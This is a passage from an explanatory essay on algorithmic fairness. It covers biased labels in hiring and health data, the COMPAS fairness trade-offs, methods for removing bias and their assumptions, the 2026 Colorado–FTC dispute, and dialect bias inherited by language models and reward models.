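Demographic parity is the easiest measure to check because it only requires counting decisions. But our manager hired 50% of A and 30% of B in both histories and so fails it in both, which means the employer can't use it to tell which history happened. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the related point that standard measures can't distinguish unjustified bias from differences in features that matter for the task.

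An apparent disparity can also depend on which decisions investigators count together. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) lists several departments separately, most of which admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Whether the overall gap was unfair depends on why women applied to those departments and why the departments had so few places, which the admission figures don't show.

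Equal error rates and calibration seem better suited to the employer's problem because they take account of who was suitable. But the employer doesn't know the true outcome for everyone, so in practice it would use the label instead. In *Fairness On The Ground*, which describes their work on fairness at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note that popular measures treat the labels as true. They add that researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

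A model can therefore score perfectly on fairness tests and still be unfair. Suppose the employer buys a model that measures skill from a work sample and copies the manager's decisions exactly. The employer tests the model against the label "was hired". The model makes no errors in either group, so its error rates are equal and it is perfectly calibrated. These results are the same whether the manager was prejudiced or even-handed. But if the manager was prejudiced, the model rejects 40% of the people in B whose skill is above 0.5 and nobody above 0.5 in A. If the manager was even-handed, it rejects nobody above 0.5 in either group.

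Testing against performance wouldn't solve this, because the people the manager wrongly rejected have no performance records. Even where everyone has a label, biased labels may not produce an obvious gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in models that trace the outlines of objects in images, errors in one group's labels could worsen results for that group or for everyone, depending on how easily the model could tell the groups apart.

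### When the measures conflict

Even an employer that knew every true outcome could have trouble satisfying these measures at the same time. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates.

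Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their measures are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

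In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence within two years. Suppose a tool rates 60% of the reoffenders in each group high-risk, and 60% of the people it rates high-risk in each group reoffend. Among 1,000 Black defendants, it correctly flags 306 of the 510 reoffenders and wrongly flags 204 of the 490 others, or 42%. Among 1,000 white defendants, it correctly flags 234 of the 390 reoffenders and wrongly flags 156 of the 610 others, or 26%. Closing this gap would mean accepting another. Chouldechova calculated that wrongly flagging Black defendants at the same rate as white defendants, while keeping the share of high-risk ratings that are correct equal across the groups, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

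Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Besides the stricter form of calibration, they require that the average score of reoffenders be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of non-reoffenders. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

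The reason is simple. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its rate of reoffending, p:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which gives p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same in both, so p must be too. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof does not assume that a computer produced the scores, so it applies equally to scores from a panel of judges.

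These theorems, which are sometimes given as the reason bias in models can't be removed, show that people must choose between standards even when they know all the facts. The third premise is about a different problem, not knowing the facts, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a single standard.

COMPAS has both problems. Its label records whether the authorities caught someone reoffending, and Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 60% of each group reoffended, and that the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show exactly 51% and 39%. The conflict that the theorems describe would disappear because the true rates would be equal, but nobody could tell this from the records. I invented these figures and know of no evidence that they are correct.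 They show only that the recorded gap doesn't settle whether there is a real one.

### Evidence from outside the records

The strongest objection to the third premise is that nobody has to rely on the records alone. The employer could run an experiment, as researchers have done with fictitious résumés, by sending the manager pairs of applicants who both have a skill of 0.6 and differ only in their group. A prejudiced manager would hire the applicant from A and reject the one from B, while an even-handed manager would hire both.

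Such experiments can even help identify individual offenders. *Reasonable Doubt* analyses experiments that sent several applications to each job. It estimates that, in one of them, employers were discriminating in at least 85% of the jobs for which they contacted both white applicants and neither Black applicant. But Kusner and Loftus warn that most aspects of a trait like ethnicity are harder to vary than a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination. An experiment today also can't reveal how a manager who retired years ago made the decisions in the archive.

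Random assignment sometimes provides evidence about past decisions. Suppose the employer assigned applicants at random to our manager or to a slightly more lenient colleague, whose bars are 0.05 lower for each group. The colleague hires a few people whom our manager would have rejected, and the employer can work out their average performance by comparing the two managers' results. If both managers are prejudiced, these extra hires average 0.475 in A and 0.675 in B, which shows that B faces a higher bar. If both are even-handed, the average is about 0.475 in each group.

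Gaebler and Goel describe a study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) that uses this idea. It estimates outcomes for defendants at the margin by using their nearly random assignment to decision-makers. Gaebler and Goel consider the approach statistically compelling, but it requires records of who made each decision, and many organisations don't assign cases at random. It also works neatly in my example because the two managers agree about which applicants are better. If they looked for different qualities, the extra people might not be the ones who narrowly missed our manager's bar.

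Finally, investigators may find a second measurement of the true outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts the cost of care in place of medical need. If someone has measured medical need separately, investigators can check how closely the cost of care matches it.

### The cost of care and the need for it

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did this for a commercial model that many American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

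The model's features came from insurance claims and did not include race. Its label was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Other developers, including universities and government agencies, used cost the same way.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. When they compared the model's scores with costs, it was roughly calibrated and looked fair. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

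But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, transport, work and childcare may have kept some people from getting treatment, and that distrust of doctors or discrimination by them may also have contributed. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

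To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on data about how ill patients turned out to be, which no model could have in advance.

They also trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

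| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it flagged. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose.

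The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the features and the training process unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that nobody can tell which differences in the records are unfair. But it depended on a better measurement, which may still have been imperfect. Doctors can only diagnose people who come to see them, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients. If some of the Black patients' illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

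The third premise is therefore true of many records taken alone, including our employer's, but other data may still provide the answer. Hospitals routinely collect the diagnoses that made this study possible, while an employer would have to test or hire some of the people it normally rejects to get comparable data.

### When the difference is real

Suppose the employer does test everyone and finds that the manager was even-handed and that fewer people in B have the skills for the job. Someone could reply that this difference results from injustice, perhaps because children in B went to worse schools. Measuring skill more accurately would not answer this objection.

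Kusner and Loftus point out that a measure of fairness can miss such injustice too. A lender could give disabled and non-disabled people who would repay an equal chance of a loan, and still turn away disabled people who can't repay because employers discriminated against them.

A real difference between groups can also lead to unfair treatment of individuals. Chicago Booth recounts that the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow studied what Phelps called statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. An employer who rejects a young woman because women seem more likely to leave and start a family may not dislike women, but is judging her by a statistic about other people. If our manager couldn't observe skill and rejected everyone in B because the group's average was low, the 30% with excellent skills would have good reason to complain.

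Research could establish why B has fewer skilled applicants. For example, it might show that a city spent less on B's schools for decades. But people who accepted that explanation could still disagree about whether the employer should lower its hiring standard, pay for training, or leave the remedy to taxpayers. Hellman's argument against compounding injustice would give the employer a reason to act but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

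The objection matters less when a model is used to allocate help according to need. Past injustice may be one reason the Black patients were sicker, but measuring their illness accurately directed more care to them. In hiring and lending, an accurate measurement of the harm past injustice did to someone can become a reason to refuse them.

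## Methods for removing bias, and what each assumes

An employer may want to remove bias from its records even if it can't tell how much they contain. Engineers can change the features, the past records, how the model is fitted, the cut-off, or how the employer gathers new data. Each method works if the bias takes a particular form, and can fail or do harm if it doesn't.

### Deleting the protected characteristic

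The simplest method is to delete the protected characteristic before training. This assumes that the remaining features don't reveal it, and that people who match on those features deserve the same score.

In the hiring example, the manager hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose the employer deletes each applicant's group but keeps a record of who belongs to a certain sports club. Membership has nothing to do with skill, but 90% of A and 10% of B are members. If the groups are the same size, 90% of members come from A, and a model trained on the manager's decisions gives these scores:

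members = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

everyone else = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32

With a cut-off of 0.4, the model accepts every member and nobody else, which is 90% of A and 10% of B. Before the deletion it accepted all of A and none of B, so the deletion helped a little, but B still does worse than it did under the prejudiced manager.

The employer could delete the club too, but several weak proxies together can predict an applicant's group as well as one strong proxy. Suppose 70% of A and 30% of B have each of five hobbies, and the hobbies are independent of each other within each group. If someone guessed that applicants with three or more of the hobbies came from A and the rest came from B, they would be right about 84% of the time.

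Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had begun building models in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

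The engineers made the models ignore those terms, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't use others. The models also favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the bias and because the models often recommended unqualified people. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

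Deletion also has little effect in some standard test data. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, measured the gap between a model's rate of positive predictions for a group and its rate for everyone. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, hiding race and sex from an ordinary model reduced the gap from 20.5 percentage points to 13.6. In data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap fell only from 11.7 points to 11.1.

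Sometimes deletion is the right correction. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, describe an invented set of records in which the success rates depend on degree and sex:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |

At every degree level, women succeed two-thirds as often as men. The records would look like this if degrees mattered equally for both sexes but someone had wrongly refused a third of the suitable women. In that case, a model that uses only the degree would rank men and women correctly. But the same figures could also arise if the women were less suitable, and then no correction would be needed.

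### Changing or reweighting the records

Engineers can also try to repair the records by changing some of the labels, as Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed. Suppose the employer has records of 100 applicants from each group, and it hired 50 from A and 30 from B. A preliminary model ranks the applicants within each group. The engineers then relabel the ten highest-ranked rejected applicants in B as "hired" and the ten lowest-ranked hires in A as "not hired", so each group has 40 hires.

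This method assumes that the groups deserve equal hiring rates and that the manager's mistakes involved the people closest to the borderline. If the manager was even-handed, the method turns ten correct rejections into errors. It may also be unlawful, since Jiang and Nachum warn that someone could interpret it as training a model on falsified data.

Kamiran and Calders also proposed a method that leaves the labels alone but makes some records count for more:

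weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

In this example, each hire from B gets a weight of 1.33 and each rejected applicant from B gets 0.86. Each hire from A gets 0.8 and each rejected applicant from A gets 1.2. After weighting, each group has 40 hires and 60 rejections.

Jiang and Nachum's method finds the weights by trial and error. For groups that don't overlap, it works as follows:

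1. Train a model with equal weights on all the records, and set a number λ (lambda) to zero for each group.
2. Subtract the share of everyone the model selects from the share of the group it selects. Call the difference Δ.
3. Replace λ with λ − sΔ, where s is a fixed step size. If the model selects a group too rarely, Δ is negative, so λ rises.
4. Give each positive label in the group a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ), and each negative label a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ).
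5. Train the model again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

If the group is the only feature in the hiring example and the employer measures the gap in average scores, both groups end up with a score of about 0.40. By then λ is about 0.42 for B, so a hire from B has a weight of 0.60 and a rejection has a weight of 0.40. These weights are reversed for A.

The method assumes that whoever produced the labels was trying to be accurate, and departed from the truth only as much as was necessary to create the disparity. For equal selection rates, this means that the bias multiplied the odds of success by the same factor for everyone in a group:

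true odds = recorded odds × a constant for the group

If the constant for B is 2, someone with recorded odds of 1 to 2 should have had odds of 1 to 1. Our prejudiced manager doesn't fit this assumption. The manager rejected everyone in B with a skill between 0.5 and 0.7, so their recorded odds were zero, and multiplying by a constant can't change that. Even if the employer had measured skill, its records would contain no hires from B in that range to give extra weight to.

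Jiang and Nachum compared their method with two others. The table gives results for equal selection rates, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Method | COMPAS error | COMPAS gap | Income error | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.5% | 20.5 | 14.2% | 11.7 |
| Adjusting scores after training | 32.5% | 2.0 | 16.6% | 1.3 |
| Constraint during training | 40.2% | 5.0 | 20.5% | 2.0 |
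| Reweighting | 35.4% | 1.6 | 16.5% | 0.4 |

Reweighting left the smallest gap in both cases, though it did not perform best in every comparison in the paper. But the paper measures errors against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a model that corrected them perfectly would appear to make more mistakes.

Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on data whose true labels they knew. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A model trained on the altered labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had specified that 10% of the digits should be twos. An employer correcting biased hiring data doesn't know the equivalent figure, which is the share of each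 group it should have hired.

### Fairness constraints during training

A constraint makes the computer look for the most accurate model among those that meet a fairness measure. Engineers often turn the constraint into a penalty:

quantity to minimise = total error + k × (gap between groups)²

A larger k reduces the gap but allows more errors. Training can be unstable, partly because a gap in yes-or-no decisions changes in jumps, so engineers have to replace it with a smoother approximation. This instability may be one reason constraints did badly in Jiang and Nachum's tests.

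People usually present a constraint as a sacrifice of accuracy for fairness. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that it can instead make a model more accurate about the truth. Suppose 200 applicants from each group take a test, and half of each group pass. In both groups, 90% of those who pass would do the job well, as would 10% of those who fail. The manager labels A correctly but labels 60% of the suitable people in B as unsuitable, whatever their test result:

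| | Passed, labelled suitable | Passed, labelled unsuitable | Failed, labelled suitable | Failed, labelled unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 36 | 64 | 4 | 96 |

Without a constraint, the computer will accept everyone in A who passed and reject everyone in B, because most people in B who passed are labeled "unsuitable". This rule disagrees with only 60 labels.

If the model must accept the same share of the people labelled suitable in each group, it can accept everyone who passed the test. That accepts 90 out of 100 in A and 36 out of 40 in B, which is 90% of each group, and disagrees with 88 labels. Rejecting everyone also meets the requirement but disagrees with 140 labels, so the model will accept everyone who passed, which is the best possible rule for using the test.

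The constraint works because the manager's false labels reduced the number of people in B labelled suitable without changing the share of them who had passed. Blum and Stangl's proof also assumes that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is equally reliable in both. Finally, the bias must be small enough that the best rule disagrees with fewer labels than rejecting everyone would. In this example, the constraint would fail if B had more than about 2.9 times as many applicants as A.

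If the manager had instead mislabelled 60% of the suitable people in B who passed, but nobody who failed, only 36 of the 46 people in B labelled suitable would have passed. That is 78%, compared with 90% in A, so the constraint would exclude the correct rule. The result also depends on which rates the employer requires to be equal. With the original labels, the correct rule accepts 10% of the people labelled unsuitable in A and 40% of those in B, so also requiring equal acceptance rates for people labelled unsuitable would exclude it.

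Favier and colleagues studied how the right method depends on the kind of bias by comparing label bias with selection bias, which removes some people from the data. If two groups truly have equal rates of success, forcing a model to select them at equal rates can correct label bias. Under selection bias, the same constraint can overcorrect.

Suppose the manager labels everyone correctly but loses the files of half the suitable people in B. The records for B now contain 55 people who passed and 95 who failed. Accepting everyone who passed would select 50% of A but only 37% of B in the records, although half of each group really passed. To raise B's rate to match A's, the model would also have to accept 20 of the 95 people in B who failed. The same model would accept about 60% of B and 50% of A if it were used on all applicants.

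This could explain an earlier experiment by Michael Wick and colleagues, in which most corrections failed under selection bias. The exception was a model that measured the gap between groups on a separate, representative set of people. This set didn't need labels, so an employer might be able to use the same method, for example by measuring the gap among all its applicants, not just those it hired.

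Favier and colleagues also ran tests on artificial data. The method that built fairness into training did best against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. Kamiran and Calders's weights should have suited selection bias but performed worse than expected. Favier's team had no theoretical explanation, but suspected that the type of model they used responds weakly to weights.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

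The employer can also keep the model unchanged and adjust the cut-offs. If its model measures skill, a lower cut-off for B can completely undo the manager's prejudice, but if the manager was even-handed, the employer will hire less skilled people from B.

Many of the more elaborate corrections lead to the same decisions as using the old scores with a different cut-off for each group. Favier and colleagues point out that this holds under the kinds of bias they study, because the corrected scores rank people within each group in the same order as before.

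Separate cut-offs for each group can't help when the model ranks people within a group incorrectly. For example, a model trained on the callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment might barely separate strong Black applicants from weak ones, and a lower cut-off would select more of both.

This method faces a legal obstacle in American hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that treats its model's score as a test result and sets different cut-offs for these groups could break this rule, even if it is trying to undo a real injustice.

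### Collecting the missing labels

Finally, the employer could hire some of the people it would normally reject and see how they do. Suppose 1,000 people from B apply, the manager rejects 700, and the employer hires 5% of those, or 35 people, by lottery. About ten of the 35 will turn out to have a skill between 0.5 and 0.7 if the manager was prejudiced, and none will if the manager was even-handed. The employer could therefore almost certainly tell from one round of lottery hires whether the manager was prejudiced.

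*Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar et al., 2022) studies a continuous version of this for university admissions. The university gives every applicant some chance of a place and updates its model as grades come in. To stop easily admitted students from dominating the data, an earlier version of the method divides each student's contribution by their chance of admission. A student who had a 5% chance counts 20 times.

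These large weights make the results unstable, because a few unusual students can change the model greatly. The same applicant might be admitted one month and rejected the next. Rateike and colleagues reduce the problem by also learning from the application details of people the university rejected, whom the earlier method ignored. They report that their method's decisions were more stable, fairer and more useful to the university than the earlier method's.

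Collecting new labels can fill in missing outcomes, but it doesn't correct biased ones. If lecturers mark one group unfairly, admitting more of its members only produces more unfair marks. To address this, Rateike and colleagues assume that true potential is equally distributed across groups, which they acknowledge may not always hold. The lottery also can't be used everywhere. A company may lose some money on a poor hire, but a hospital can't deliberately withhold treatment from patients to find out who needed it.

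### What the data cannot confirm

Apart from the lottery, each of these methods needs an assumption about what went wrong. The existing records can't confirm that assumption, but they can sometimes rule it out. In the records of men and women with degrees, every man with a doctorate succeeded and no man with a bachelor's degree did. In Favier and colleagues' model of label bias, this means none of the men's labels can be wrong, so the true success rate for men is 71%. For women it can be at most 41%. This rules out the assumption that men and women deserved equal rates and that label bias alone created the difference.

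But even when the records fit an assumption, they may not show how large the correction should be. In another invented example, 50 of 90 men and 40 of 90 women succeed. Favier and colleagues show that if both sexes deserved the same success rate, that rate could be anything from 33% to 67%. An employer could assume equality and still not know whether it had been too harsh on women, too generous to men, or both.

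Most of the methods also need people's protected characteristics:

| Method | When it uses the protected characteristic |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Only to check the results |
| Relabelling or reweighting | During training |
| Fairness constraints | During training, and sometimes for each decision |
| Separate cut-offs | For each decision |
| Collecting missing labels | To check the results, and for any further correction |

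Companies often lack data on protected characteristics. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants for their race except for certain loans, such as mortgages. Using a characteristic only in training carries less legal risk than using it for each decision, but it can work less well. When Jiang and Nachum hid race and sex from the reweighted model when it made decisions, the gap in the income data was 3.3 points instead of 0.4, and the error rose from 16.5% to 17.4%. Employers also risk a court treating a change made to help one group as intentional discrimination against another, which is the concern behind the disparate-impact dispute.

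Obermeyer and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties when they repaired the health algorithm, because they had a better measure of illness and could use it as the label. Where such a measure exists, starting with it is usually better than starting with any of the methods above.

### Does removing bias add bias?

Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science, argued in an opinion piece that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding bias to it. In his view, a formula that contains no information about race or sex can't be racist or sexist, any more than y = ax + b can, so people who alter its results to favour certain groups are introducing a prejudice that wasn't there.

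In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, the statistician Andrew Gelman replies that if x is biased, then ax + b will be too. Someone who knew the size of the bias in x could subtract it first. Gelman admits that we rarely know the size in practice, but sees no reason why a correction can't at least reduce the bias.

Gelman also thinks Domingos is partly right. A system can favour a group in one setting and disadvantage it in another, so a correction that helps in one place may do harm elsewhere. Every correction also adds a part that can go wrong. But Gelman finds Domingos too confident that existing algorithms are unbiased, since people chose their structure and inputs.

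Domingos is right that a correction is deliberate weighting, but that weighting can either remove a bias or add one. Suppose an employer adds 0.1 to the review scores of everyone in group B. If managers had marked them all down by 0.1, this removes a bias. If the reviews were accurate, it adds one, and only then is Domingos's slogan true. The employer may not be able to tell from its records which case applies.

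### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

A similar dispute has entered American politics. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies using AI to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, and the state replaced it before it took effect.

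Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a loan or medical care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a person who gets a bad result must receive a plain explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the text of the law, requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state relies on existing civil rights laws to deal with discrimination itself, and the new law sets out how courts should divide blame between a model's developer and the company using it.

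On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy against what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. President Trump had ordered it to address state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs", and the FTC (2026) named Colorado's as an example. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

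The FTC argues that Colorado's new law could push companies to steer their models' results without telling anyone, because they may be liable when their customers use a model in a discriminatory way. The FTC adds that federal law may override state laws that require such deception. A company could protect itself by disclosing what it does, but a sentence buried in its terms of service might not be enough. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count as steering.

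The proposal is a change of direction for the FTC. In April 2024, the FTC and other federal agencies warned in the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that data containing historical bias could lead to unlawful discrimination. Two years later, the FTC said that companies might break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers, according to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026).

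The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, denied that removing bias makes a system less accurate or deceives anyone. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two allies argued that the policy would violate free speech by letting the government judge which answers are accurate enough, and that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws this way.

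Others accepted parts of the FTC's case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that laws like Colorado's raise free speech problems, but preferred education to regulation for addressing worries about accuracy. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements about their products.

The FTC has a strong case when a company promises accuracy and secretly does something else. If our manager was even-handed and a software vendor quietly forced equal hiring rates, the employer would get worse recommendations than it had paid for. But if the manager was prejudiced, a successful correction would make the model better at predicting skill and worse at predicting the manager's decisions. Whether a correction suppresses accuracy therefore depends on what the customer wanted the model to predict. The law firm ZwillGen makes a related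 criticism in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), arguing that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

The conflict with Colorado may also be smaller than the FTC suggests. Arnold & Porter note that state rules against discrimination could arguably coexist with honest disclosure, because a company can correct its model and tell its customers that it did. The FTC might reply that such corrections are hard to explain fully.

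Public comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. If the FTC adopts it, the policy will guide the agency's enforcement, but the courts will have to decide whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

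## Language models trained on human text and human ratings

The FTC's proposal also covers chatbots, which run on language models. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to produce text, then usually tune it on ratings of its answers. An employer can give the model an application and ask whether to interview the applicant, although nobody trained it on that employer's past decisions. Human bias can still enter the model through the text and the ratings.

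### Two routes into the model

The first stage of training produces a base model, which predicts each word of a text from the words before it. The earlier words are the features and the next word is the label. If writers more often continue "the engineer said that" with "he" than with "she", the model learns to do the same.

A base model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers tune it. They train it on examples of good answers and ask people to pick the better of two answers. Many developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike a dialect or a point of view, the reward model can learn to give it lower scores.

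Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for what this tuning approximates:

probability after tuning = probability before tuning × e^(β × reward) / Z

β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model refers to an engineer as "he" 75% of the time and "she" 25% of the time. If both words get the same reward, the tuned model will keep those percentages, because tuning doesn't change a preference that doesn't affect the reward. If the reward triples the weight of "she", the two words become equally likely. But the same reward would also triple the weight of "she" for nurses. If the base model already uses "she" for nurses 75% of the time, the tuned model would use it 90% of the time.

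*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined model-written stories whose prompts didn't specify a person's gender. Each stage of tuning raised the odds that the model would make the person female, and the final odds were 3.14 times the base model's. But the tuned model kept the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do.

An employer can sometimes replace a hiring model's single label with a better one, much as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical costs with illness in a health care model. A language model has no single label to replace, because every word of its training text serves as a label, and hardly any of these labels record whether someone suits a job. The human ratings add more labels, mostly for answers on other subjects.

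Bias from the training text can also carry over into reward models, which learn from human ratings. Christian and colleagues compared how ten reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the ratings and the training process were identical, so better raters would not necessarily remove a bias that came from the text.

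Evidence about prejudice in the ratings themselves is less clear. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on texts that a program had translated into African American English. The models were about four percentage points less accurate at predicting which answers people preferred than they were with the original texts. But on pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American English versions higher on average. Awkward machine translation may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

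### What models say and what they do

Tuning can remove open prejudice but leave a hidden form of it. The best-known evidence comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning and differed only in dialect, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

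The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared what language models say about African Americans with how they judge writers of African American English. When GPT-4 was asked openly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious", but for writers of the dialect they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others.

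Hofmann and colleagues also compare GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which it tuned on such ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of open stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of hidden stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be chance. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings. The researchers suggest that developers filter out and penalise open racism because they recognise it, but that few recognise prejudice against a dialect. In the formula, the reward would then hardly differ between the answers, so the associations learned from the text would remain.

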